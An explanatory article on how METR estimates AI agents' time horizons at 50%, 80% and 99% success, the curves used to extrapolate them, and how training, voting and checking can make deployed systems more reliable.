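Task length is one measure of how hard a task is for AI. METR, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, California, estimates how long a task AI agents can complete, defining length as the time a skilled person would need. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Its 80% and 99% horizons are shorter, because agents tend to fail less often on shorter tasks. If all three grow by the same factor, reliability is improving as fast as average performance on this measure, even if the 99% horizon is hundreds of times shorter than the 50% one.

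### How METR estimates a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that a program can mark each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions as the AI. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For two people, this is the square root of the product of their times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

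Each model attempts every task about six to eight times. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is 1/2. Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any other success rate p:

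horizon at p = h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β)

The fraction (1 − p)/p is 1/4 for p = 80% and 1/99 for p = 99%, so the slope alone determines how much shorter the 80% and 99% horizons are than the 50% horizon.

| Slope β | 50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon | 50% horizon ÷ 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 1 | 4 | 99 |
| 0.86 | 5 | 207 |
| 0.6 | 10 | About 2,100 |

A modest change in the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon has a large effect on the 99% horizon. If the ratio doubles from five to ten and the 50% horizon stays the same, the 99% horizon becomes ten times shorter.

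A two-hour horizon measures how much human labour an agent can replace at a given success rate, not how long it can work alone, according to one of the method's main developers, writing for METR (2026). Agents usually finish much faster than people. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Differences between runs therefore accounted for at most about a third of the variance on those tasks, similar to GPT-5's share on the OSWorld desktop tasks.

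### Whether the gap between 50% and 80% has changed

In METR's original study, the 50% horizon of leading models doubled every 212 days between 2019 and early 2025, and the 80% horizon every 213 days. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord points out that this difference is much smaller than the margin of error, which was 40 days for the 50% horizon. But a real difference in growth rates could also fall within that margin. If the 80% horizon had doubled every 230 days, the ratio between the two horizons would have grown by about 75% over six years.

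Later models seem to show a wider gap. The 80% horizons for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 are METR results that tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is calculated from METR's later corrections.

| Model | Set of tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Original | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 |
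| o3 | Original | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Original | 1 hour 26 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5 | Original | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Enlarged | 11 hours 59 minutes | About 1 hour 10 minutes | About 10 |

Much of this apparent widening is probably a measurement artifact. Until March 2026, METR's software included a penalty that made every curve too shallow, which generally lowered the 80% horizons. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted the original data without this penalty. The new slopes, 1.07 for o3 and 1.11 for GPT-5, give ratios of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon of 3.7 and 3.5, close to the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

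In January 2026 METR also expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. GPT-5's estimated 50% horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although some of each change was due to chance and new testing software. In Zhao's fits, 15 of 32 models had a ratio below four on the original tasks, but only one of 20 did on the enlarged set. Claude Opus 4.6's ratio is therefore not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

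Its ratio of 10 also depends heavily on a few failures at easy tasks. If a curve predicts 99.9% success on very short tasks and the model achieves only 90%, fitting the curve to those failures flattens all of it. A flatter curve has a longer 50% horizon and a shorter 80% one. METR tested this by counting every result on tasks under 15 minutes as a success. Although the change only added successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours, which brings the ratio below 5.

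Errors in the human times also flatten the curve. METR estimates that 80% of individual times are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. When some tasks are assigned the wrong length, easy and hard tasks are mixed together, so success appears to depend less on length than it really does. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6 with four kinds of curve. The ratios are calculated from METR's figures.

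| Curve | Ratio before correction | Corrected 50% horizon | Corrected 80% horizon | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, slope fitted to this model | 10 | 7 hours 38 minutes | 1 hour 16 minutes | 6.0 |
| Logistic, success never above 99.5% | 9 | 7 hours 4 minutes | 1 hour 25 minutes | 5.0 |
| Logistic, one slope for all models | 5 | 7 hours 51 minutes | 1 hour 30 minutes | 5.2 |
| Weibull | 10 | 6 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 14 minutes | 5.5 |

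METR warns against putting much weight on the corrected horizons because the extrapolation is very uncertain. Still, the correction brings four quite different ratios to between five and six.

In METR's comparison, the logistic curve with one slope for all models also best predicted results on unseen tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that it beats separate slopes on nearly all their measures. With a shared slope, the ratio is the same for every model by assumption. The curve's better predictions mean the data are too noisy to support a separate ratio for each model, but they don't prove that the ratios are equal.

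The evidence is therefore consistent with a ratio that has stayed at roughly four to six. The ratio may have grown somewhat, but there is no good evidence that it has shrunk. Even the 50% horizon is very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

Growth rates are easier to estimate than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. If every human time were too long by the same factor, all horizons would be too long by that factor and the ratio between them would stay the same, but errors that differ between tasks can change it.

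The time a task takes humans also doesn't track its difficulty for AI evenly. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. The curve was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so a two-minute task was almost as hard for AI as a half-hour one. This makes a jump in horizon from three minutes to 30 much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. It could also distort the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons, because a small change in ability moves a horizon a long way where the curve is flat. For o3 and GPT-5, the 80% horizons of 20 and 25 minutes fall within the flat stretch, while the 50% horizons lie beyond it.

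By May 2026, the tasks were nearly too easy for leading models, and METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. In one open-ended task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Such work can't be scored automatically, so disagreement between human judges becomes another source of variation.

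The 50% horizon has grown faster in recent years. On the enlarged task set, METR estimated that it doubled every 131 days for models released since 2023 (confidence interval 107 to 161 days) and every 89 days for those released since 2024. If the ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons stays level, the 80% horizon is growing just as fast.

### Three curves and their 99% horizons

METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. To estimate one, researchers have to choose a curve and extend it beyond the data, and the estimates from three candidate curves differ widely.

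Ord proposed the simplest curve in May 2025. It assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The 50% horizon, h, is then the agent's half-life:

success rate = 2^(−t/h)

If a long task is a chain of short steps and failing any step fails the task, doubling the task's length squares the success rate. An agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would then succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks. The horizon at success rate p, meaning the task length at which the agent succeeds with that probability, is h × ln(p)/ln(0.5), where h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 1/69 of it.

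Ord found that this curve fitted METR's original data about as well as the logistic curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. It predicts a 50-to-80 ratio of 3.1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured ratio was 3.9, a difference he considered within the margin of error. The curve also gives a simple explanation for horizons that grow together, because halving the failure rate doubles every horizon.

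In early 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, which engineers often use for the lifetimes of machine parts. It adds a number, κ, that lets the failure rate change during a task:

success rate = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

This is Ord's curve when κ is 1, but when κ is below 1 the failure rate falls as the task goes on. With κ = 0.7, for example, the rate is 19% lower after two hours than after one. The horizon at success rate p is h × (ln(p)/ln(0.5))^(1/κ), where h is the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon is therefore about 1/69 of the 50% horizon when κ is 1, and about 1/423 when κ is 0.7.

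Hamilton estimated κ at between about 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord explains that he changed his mind because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have convinced him, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. He now expects agents to do better than his original curve predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

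Hamilton found no correlation between κ and model size, although larger and more powerful models had lower failure rates. Most of these models' sizes are unpublished, so this mainly compares more capable models with less capable ones. Ord also notes that κ changed little as models improved over the years. If so, progress has stretched the curve without changing its shape, and the 50%, 80% and 99% horizons have all grown by the same factor.

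But the estimates for single models are noisy. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a low κ, as people do, because its 50% horizon was long but its 80% horizon was only average. Its estimated κ was similar to that of other models, which puzzled him.

The third curve is METR's logistic curve. The table uses a slope that makes the 50% horizon five times the 80% horizon, in line with the corrected figures for Claude Opus 4.6. The last column applies each curve to a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

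| Curve | 50% ÷ 80% horizon | 50% ÷ 99% horizon | 50% ÷ 99.9% horizon | 99% horizon if the 50% horizon is 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 3.1 | 69 | 693 | 10 minutes |
| Logistic, β = 0.86 | 5.0 | 207 | About 3,000 | 3½ minutes |
| Weibull, κ = 0.7 | 5.0 | 423 | About 11,400 | 1¾ minutes |

The logistic and Weibull curves in the table agree at both 50% and 80%, so measuring those two horizons could not distinguish them. They differ by a factor of two at 99% and almost four at 99.9%. Small changes in κ have an even larger effect on the 99% horizon, which is 1/110 of the 50% horizon if κ is 0.9 and 1/1,160 if κ is 0.6.

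Ord reports a much larger disagreement at 99%, where the Weibull curve's horizon is only a twentieth as long as the logistic curve's. This gap is wider than the one in the table, perhaps because curves fitted separately to the same results need not agree at 80%. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". In METR's test on unseen tasks, the Weibull curve and most versions of the logistic curve predicted about equally well.

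### How differences between tasks affect the curves

None of these curves can show whether an agent failed because the task was too hard for it or because it made a chance mistake on that attempt.

Suppose an agent's failure rate is constant within each task, but its half-life is ten hours on half the tasks and one hour on the rest.

| Task length | Success on easier tasks | Success on harder tasks | Average |
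|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 93% | 50% | 72% |
| 2 hours | 87% | 25% | 56% |
| 4 hours | 76% | 6% | 41% |

If every task had the same constant failure rate, doubling the task length would square the average success rate, so 56% at two hours would become 31% at four. The actual average at four hours is 41%, so the failure rate seems to fall as tasks get longer, even though it stays constant within each task. Ord raised this possibility in his first essay.

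Zhao proves more generally that a Weibull curve with a κ of 0.7 could come from tasks in which the failure rate falls, stays constant or rises as the agent works. Hamilton's result therefore describes well how average success changes with task length, but it doesn't show that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task.

Repeated attempts can help separate the two causes. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if attempts were independent and tasks of equal length were equally hard, a model would get the same result on every attempt for about 60% of tasks. The actual figure was 83%. Much of what looks like chance in METR's curves must therefore come from tasks that a model almost always or almost never completes.

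Zhao cites a stricter horizon calculated by Merlet Echavarría, the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row. On average, this was about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. With a logistic slope of 0.86, it would be about seven times shorter if tasks of the same length were equally hard, and no shorter if agents were perfectly consistent, either always or never solving a given task. The real agents were between these extremes, but closer to perfect consistency.

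Zhao also used pairs of attempts to estimate how the failure rate changes within a task. The results suggested that the rate does not fall steadily, and may rise, for all five of the most capable models tested on the original tasks and for three of five on the enlarged set. But when Zhao used only the tasks in the enlarged set that people had timed, this pattern was no longer clear for any leading model.

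The estimate also assumes that the start of a long task is no harder than a short task with the same steps. Zhao tested this by giving an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model chains of calculations with 24 or 48 steps. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of inputs in the prompt. A 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model's accuracy fell even more on the first 48 steps of a 96-step task. The tasks were artificial, but they show that an agent's chance of failing at an early step can depend on how long the whole task is.

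Differences between tasks also make "80% success" ambiguous. According to *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, it could mean an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length, or on a randomly chosen task of that length. The two horizons are the same at 50%, but at 80% the second is shorter, because unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it. The post's full title puts the resulting error in 80% horizons at an order of magnitude. METR's curve pools tasks of similar length, so its figures seem closer to the second meaning. If so, a user who knows which tasks an agent handles well could get 80% success on tasks much longer than METR's 80% horizon.

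### The shortage of evidence near 99%

On the three curves, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have a 99% horizon of between two and ten minutes. METR would need many more tasks of about that length to measure it directly. It gives this as one reason for not reporting 99% horizons, along with the difficulty of timing people on very short tasks and the effect of faulty tasks.

METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons. This is reasonable as long as models improve by the same factor at every task length. It could fail if agents have a small chance of making a careless mistake on any task, however short. METR's curve with a maximum success rate of 99.5% represents this case. The ceiling hardly affects the 50% horizon, but with a slope of 0.86 it more than halves the 99% horizon. It also means there is no 99.9% horizon, however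 long the 50% horizon becomes. METR based the ceiling loosely on research in which people failed between one in 200 and one in 100 trivial tasks.

Only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in METR's enlarged set had measured human times when METR released it. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. When it left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of public AI research tasks.

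Horizons measured on everyday work could be much shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He calculated that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times as long as the one for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the one for Google's. METR did not measure the extrapolated horizons, and the companies' tasks were messier than METR's and different in kind. The gap is therefore a good reason not to apply METR's figures to a workplace, though it gives little reason to doubt them for METR's own tasks.

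### Comparing agents with people

People also fail more often on longer tasks. In METR's original data, they succeeded on about half of 90-minute tasks. If their chance of failing in each minute had stayed constant, their success rate would have dropped to about 6% at 12 hours, but Ord notes that it was still above 20%. This may be because people are better than agents at noticing and correcting their own mistakes. But the figures also combine people of different ability, which can make the failure rate seem to fall over time, just as combining tasks of different difficulty can.

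The professionals METR hired would therefore fail to meet a 99% standard on long tasks, as would the agents. One alternative is a human-relative horizon, the longest task on which an agent succeeds at least as often as people do. The required success rate depends on how often people succeed at each task length, so an agent can match people on a long task that both usually fail.

As a rough example using Hamilton's curves, suppose people have a 50% horizon of 90 minutes and a κ of 0.37, and an agent has GPT-5's original 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and a κ of 0.7.

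| Task length | People's success rate | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 74% | 90% |
| 1 hour | 55% | 68% |
| 3 hours 40 minutes | 38% | 38% |
| 12 hours | 22% | 11% |

The agent does better than people on tasks shorter than about 3 hours 40 minutes, its human-relative horizon, and worse on longer ones. That figure depends heavily on how well people do. If people's 50% horizon were three hours instead of 90 minutes, the agent's human-relative horizon would fall to about 1 hour 40 minutes. If the agent's κ were closer to the human value, a small change in either success curve could move the point where the curves cross by many hours, or they might not cross at all.

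METR's professionals had little background knowledge of the tasks and worked under time pressure, so they may have failed more often than people doing their usual jobs. The human curve also implies that people fail nearly 3% of one-second tasks, well above the 0.5% to 1% that METR mentions for trivial tasks. The Weibull curve may therefore overstate how often people fail very short tasks, and could do the same for AI agents.

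## Reducing variation without a larger model

METR measures time horizons for agents that get no second try and no outside check. A company using an agent can train it further, run it several times and compare the answers, or check its work before acting on it. These methods take computing time but don't need a larger model.

### Training a model to repeat its successes

Reinforcement learning is simplest where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A model that used to solve a problem once in ten attempts may then solve it nine times in ten. Pass@1, the success rate on single attempts, therefore moves towards pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

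In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities. In one experiment, it raised the share of training problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model given 128 attempts at each problem solved about 9% more problems before the training than after it.

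The success rates on individual problems show why. After training, a 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems nearly 100% of the time and fewer just 10% or 20% of the time, but there were also more problems it never solved. It became more consistent partly because it now always failed some problems it had occasionally solved before.

Later work partly disagrees. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that training let models solve some problems they couldn't solve before, but that they also lost the ability to solve a growing number of others. *Ring-Zero* (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model and found that pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) is closer to Yue's view. It concludes that training changes which answers a model gives but not how it represents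 arithmetic errors internally.

This dispute matters more for capability than for reliability. Someone who needs the same task done correctly every time benefits from a higher pass@1 even if the model learns nothing new. There seems to be a lot of room for improvement. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, and all of them left pass@1 more than 40 points below the original model's pass@256. However, Milletarì and Kundu warn that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what a model will achieve after training.

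The gains extend to agents. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) gave agents eight attempts at each task. After training on short demonstrations, an agent solved 24 tasks at least once, but 15 of them only once or twice. Training on longer demonstrations mostly made such fragile successes repeatable.

One limit is that ordinary reinforcement learning can't learn from a problem if every attempt fails, because there is no success to reinforce (*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, 2026). A larger model also still helps. In *Ring-Zero*, the trillion-parameter model reached 89% on a mathematics competition after 3,600 training steps, while a 104-billion-parameter model reached 72% after 5,200.

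The training goal is another limit. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues note that standard methods maximise the expected success of a single run, so a one-point gain counts equally on any task. If the goal were eight successes in a row, a small gain on a task with a 90% success rate would count about 60 times as much as the same gain at 50%. Training for pass@k instead gives more weight to tasks that the model rarely solves. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that this can lower pass@1.

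### Rewarding consistency directly

Developers can also reward consistency. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) did this for systems that look up documents before they answer. During training, the model answered six wordings of each question four times each. An answer earned more reward if it shared words with the answers to the other wordings, and also if it was correct. The table shows results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

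| Question set | Right answers | Agreement between wordings | Reduction in errors | Reduction in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 56% → 77% | 77.8% → 91.3% | 1.9-fold | 2.6-fold |
| HotpotQA | 37% → 45% | 62.5% → 73.6% | 1.1-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 2Wiki | 28% → 39% | 65.5% → 77.8% | 1.2-fold | 1.6-fold |
| MuSiQue | 8% → 23% | 48.2% → 72.3% | 1.2-fold | 1.9-fold |

On all four sets, variation between wordings shrank faster than errors, although the model stayed the same size. In a smaller test with a 3-billion-parameter model, rewarding both accuracy and consistency improved each one more than rewarding only that one did.

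*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that scores a robot's progress on a task. Training penalised the model for giving different scores when the instruction was reworded. For one kind of rewording, the penalty reduced a measure of sensitivity from 0.168 to 0.048 and prediction error from 1.003 to 0.319.

On MuSiQue, the trained model's answers to different wordings agreed 72% of the time, but only 23% of its answers were right, so it was often consistently wrong. One common method trains a model to respond to many related prompts as it already responds to a single reference prompt. If the reference response is faulty, the fault can spread to the responses to the other prompts. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites evidence that consistency training can worsen unwanted behaviour that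 a model already has.

### Taking a vote

Voting needs no extra training. The system asks a model the same question several times and takes the most common answer. If each of five independent answers is right with probability p, at least three are right with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

The three terms cover exactly three, four and five right answers.

| One answer | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
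|---|---|---|
| 40% | 31.7% | 15.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68.3% | 84.6% |
| 90% | 99.1% | Over 99.999% |

Taking the majority vote of five answers cuts the failure rate almost twelvefold when each answer has a 90% chance of being correct, using five times the computing. When that chance is 40%, voting raises the failure rate, and adding more votes raises it further.

These figures assume that all the wrong answers are the same. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that voting can work even when a model is usually wrong, as long as its wrong answers are scattered. If a model is right 40% of the time and its wrong answers never match, the right answer wins outright in 66% of votes among five samples, compared with 32% when the wrong answers are identical. Voting therefore reduces scattered errors, but it makes a systematic error more common if the model already makes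 that error most of the time.

Most benchmarks contain some tasks that a model usually fails, so voting raises the average less than the table suggests. Suppose that success rates across tasks follow a beta distribution with a + b = 1, in which half the variance lies within tasks, and that wrong answers to a question always match. Five votes then raise a 90% average to only 91.6%, and unlimited votes raise it to 92.3%. The chance of eight successes in a row on the same task rises more, from 76% to 92.3% with unlimited votes, because the system then always gives the same answer to a given question.

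Adding more answers to a majority vote can lower average accuracy, as *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes. If a model has a 90% chance of answering each of half the questions correctly and a 40% chance on each of the rest, its average accuracy is 65.0% with one answer, 66.2% with three and 57.7% with 25. Accuracy on the easier questions soon approaches 100%, while accuracy on the harder ones keeps falling.

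Some developers also use votes as a training reward when they have no answer key. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding agreement with the majority pushes the probability of the most likely answer towards 100%, whether or not that answer is right. In *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026), training had settled on one answer for 1,792 questions, and none of those answers changed later in training. When two answers start out close together, chance in the first few samples can decide which one the model settles on. The training then replaces variation between a model's repeated answers with variation between training runs.

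### A million steps without an error

Voting works best when a system applies it to each small step of a task. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

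The system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. Each call asked for one move and the resulting position of the disks. The system repeated the call until one answer had appeared three more times than any other. It discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. The system completed the whole puzzle without a mistake.

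If an answer is right with probability p and has a single wrong rival, the chance that it wins by k votes is

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

The model's error rate on short answers was around one in 1,000, so without voting it would have effectively no chance of completing more than a million moves. Requiring a three-vote lead reduces the error rate to about one in a billion per move, which gives a 99.9% chance of completing the puzzle. This takes about three calls per move on average. By the same formula, a puzzle with a billion moves would need only one more vote per move. The total number of calls grows with the number of steps s as s × ln(s), which is only slightly faster than the number of steps itself.

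The puzzle suited this method unusually well. Every prompt contained the full strategy and the current position, so the model only had to carry out the next move. Each move had one right answer that software could match exactly. The method also required the model to be more likely to give that answer than any wrong one. If a wrong move had been more likely at even one position, voting would probably have ruined the whole run.

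Errors also had to be nearly independent. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 moves, the model never made a mistake on the same move twice. But during the full puzzle, a few moves had much higher error rates than the rest, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Without the rule for discarding suspicious answers, many more moves would have started with two wrong votes.

An ordinary computer program can solve the Towers of Hanoi, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the puzzle to test whether a model could follow a known plan for a very long time. Most workplace tasks don't come with such a plan, and we don't yet know whether people can divide them into steps this small. Larger steps quickly become impractical, because the computation needed for voting rises exponentially with the number of moves in each answer.

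### Checking answers before using them

Testing each answer can find a right answer that voting would reject. If the test identifies right answers perfectly and the system can make up to k attempts, the system's success rate rises from pass@1 to pass@k. When every attempt fails, the system can report this instead of giving a wrong answer.

The possible gain is large, as results over 20 attempts at each business task in *One Success Isn't Reliability* show.

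| Model | Succeeded in all 20 attempts | Succeeded at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 17.6% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 10.9% | 89.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 84.8% |

OpenAI's more capable GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58.3% of single attempts. With up to 20 attempts and a perfect check of each one, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model could therefore complete far more of the tasks than Astra does on one try. But the benchmark's marking program is given the correct final state of the company's records, which a real company usually doesn't have. The system would also need to undo each failed attempt, which may be impossible once it has sent a payment or an email.

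Automatic software tests and proof checkers come closest to a perfect check. Tests can still miss faults in cases they don't cover. A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that someone has translated the original question correctly into formal language.

Where neither is available, developers often use a second model as the checker. Its value depends on how often the two models make the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

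e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)),

where e₁ and e₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the rates are 10% and 5%, both models accept 0.5% of false claims when their errors are independent, and 5% when the more accurate model's errors are all shared. At a correlation of 0.3, the figure is about 2.5%, five times the rate for independent errors, so about half of the more accurate model's errors go unnoticed.

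### How often models share their mistakes

The measured correlations between models' errors are high. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

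Adding more models therefore helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge how pairs of sentences were related. With n models and an average error correlation of ρ, the number of effectively independent votes is

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could raise that to only about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, but they would have been right 99.99% of the time if their errors had been independent.

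In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a perfect check of the models' answers could have scored that high.

Even a perfect check can't help when every model gets a question wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that all 67 models failed the same 5.2% of questions on a mathematics benchmark, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from correlations between pairs of models. The 5.2% figure is based on only 17 questions.

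Using models from different companies helps only a little. In one comparison, Gorbett and colleagues read each model's judgement from its internal activity and found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when they read the judgements another way.

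Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Faulty answer keys could explain part of this correlation. Still, the result fits Tan and colleagues' finding that inconsistent errors become rarer as models grow, while self-consistent errors do not.

Shared errors can become rarer even as the correlation between models' errors rises. Suppose two models' error rates both fall from 10% to 1% while their correlation rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The rate at which both accept a false claim falls from 3.7% to 0.5%. But the second model now cuts undetected errors only by a factor of two, down from 2.7.

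### What the extra computing buys

The table applies these methods to model A, which has a 90% chance of solving each task, and model B, which always solves the same 90% of tasks. In this example, B also gives the same wrong answer every time it attempts one of the remaining tasks. The costs exclude the checks.

| Method | Average calls per task for A | A's failure rate | B's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
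| One answer | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Majority of five | 5 | 0.9% | 10% |
| First answer to lead by three | 3.7 | 0.14% | 10% |
| Perfect check, up to five attempts | 1.1 | 0.001% | 10%, all detected |

Longer reasoning is another way to spend computing, though in Humanity's First Exam it helped much more with text than with pictures.

A deployed system can therefore become reliable faster than the model inside it. If A's success rate rises from 90% to 95%, its failure rate halves, but the failure rate of a system that waits until one answer leads by three votes falls more than ninefold, from 0.14% to 0.015%.

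A voting system can also improve more slowly than the model it uses. Suppose a model fails 10% of the time, half through scattered errors and half on tasks it always gets wrong. Voting removes nearly all the scattered errors, which leaves a failure rate of about 5%. If a new model makes no scattered errors but still fails the same tasks, its failure rate halves, while the voting system's stays at about 5%.

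## What a high-stakes threshold demands and how much testing can show

Voting and checking can cut a system's failure rate from one in ten to one in a thousand or lower. Whether that is low enough depends on how much harm a failure does. Industries that build shutdown systems, aircraft and cars already have written limits on failure rates, and some of these are too strict to confirm by testing alone.

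### Failure limits in other industries

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with one failure limit per demand and another per hour. According to Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial equipment, the per-demand limit applies to functions needed at most once a year, and the per-hour limit to those needed more often.

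| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Below 1 in 10 | Below 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | Below 1 in 100 | Below 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | Below 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | Below 1 in 10,000 | Below 1 in 100 million |

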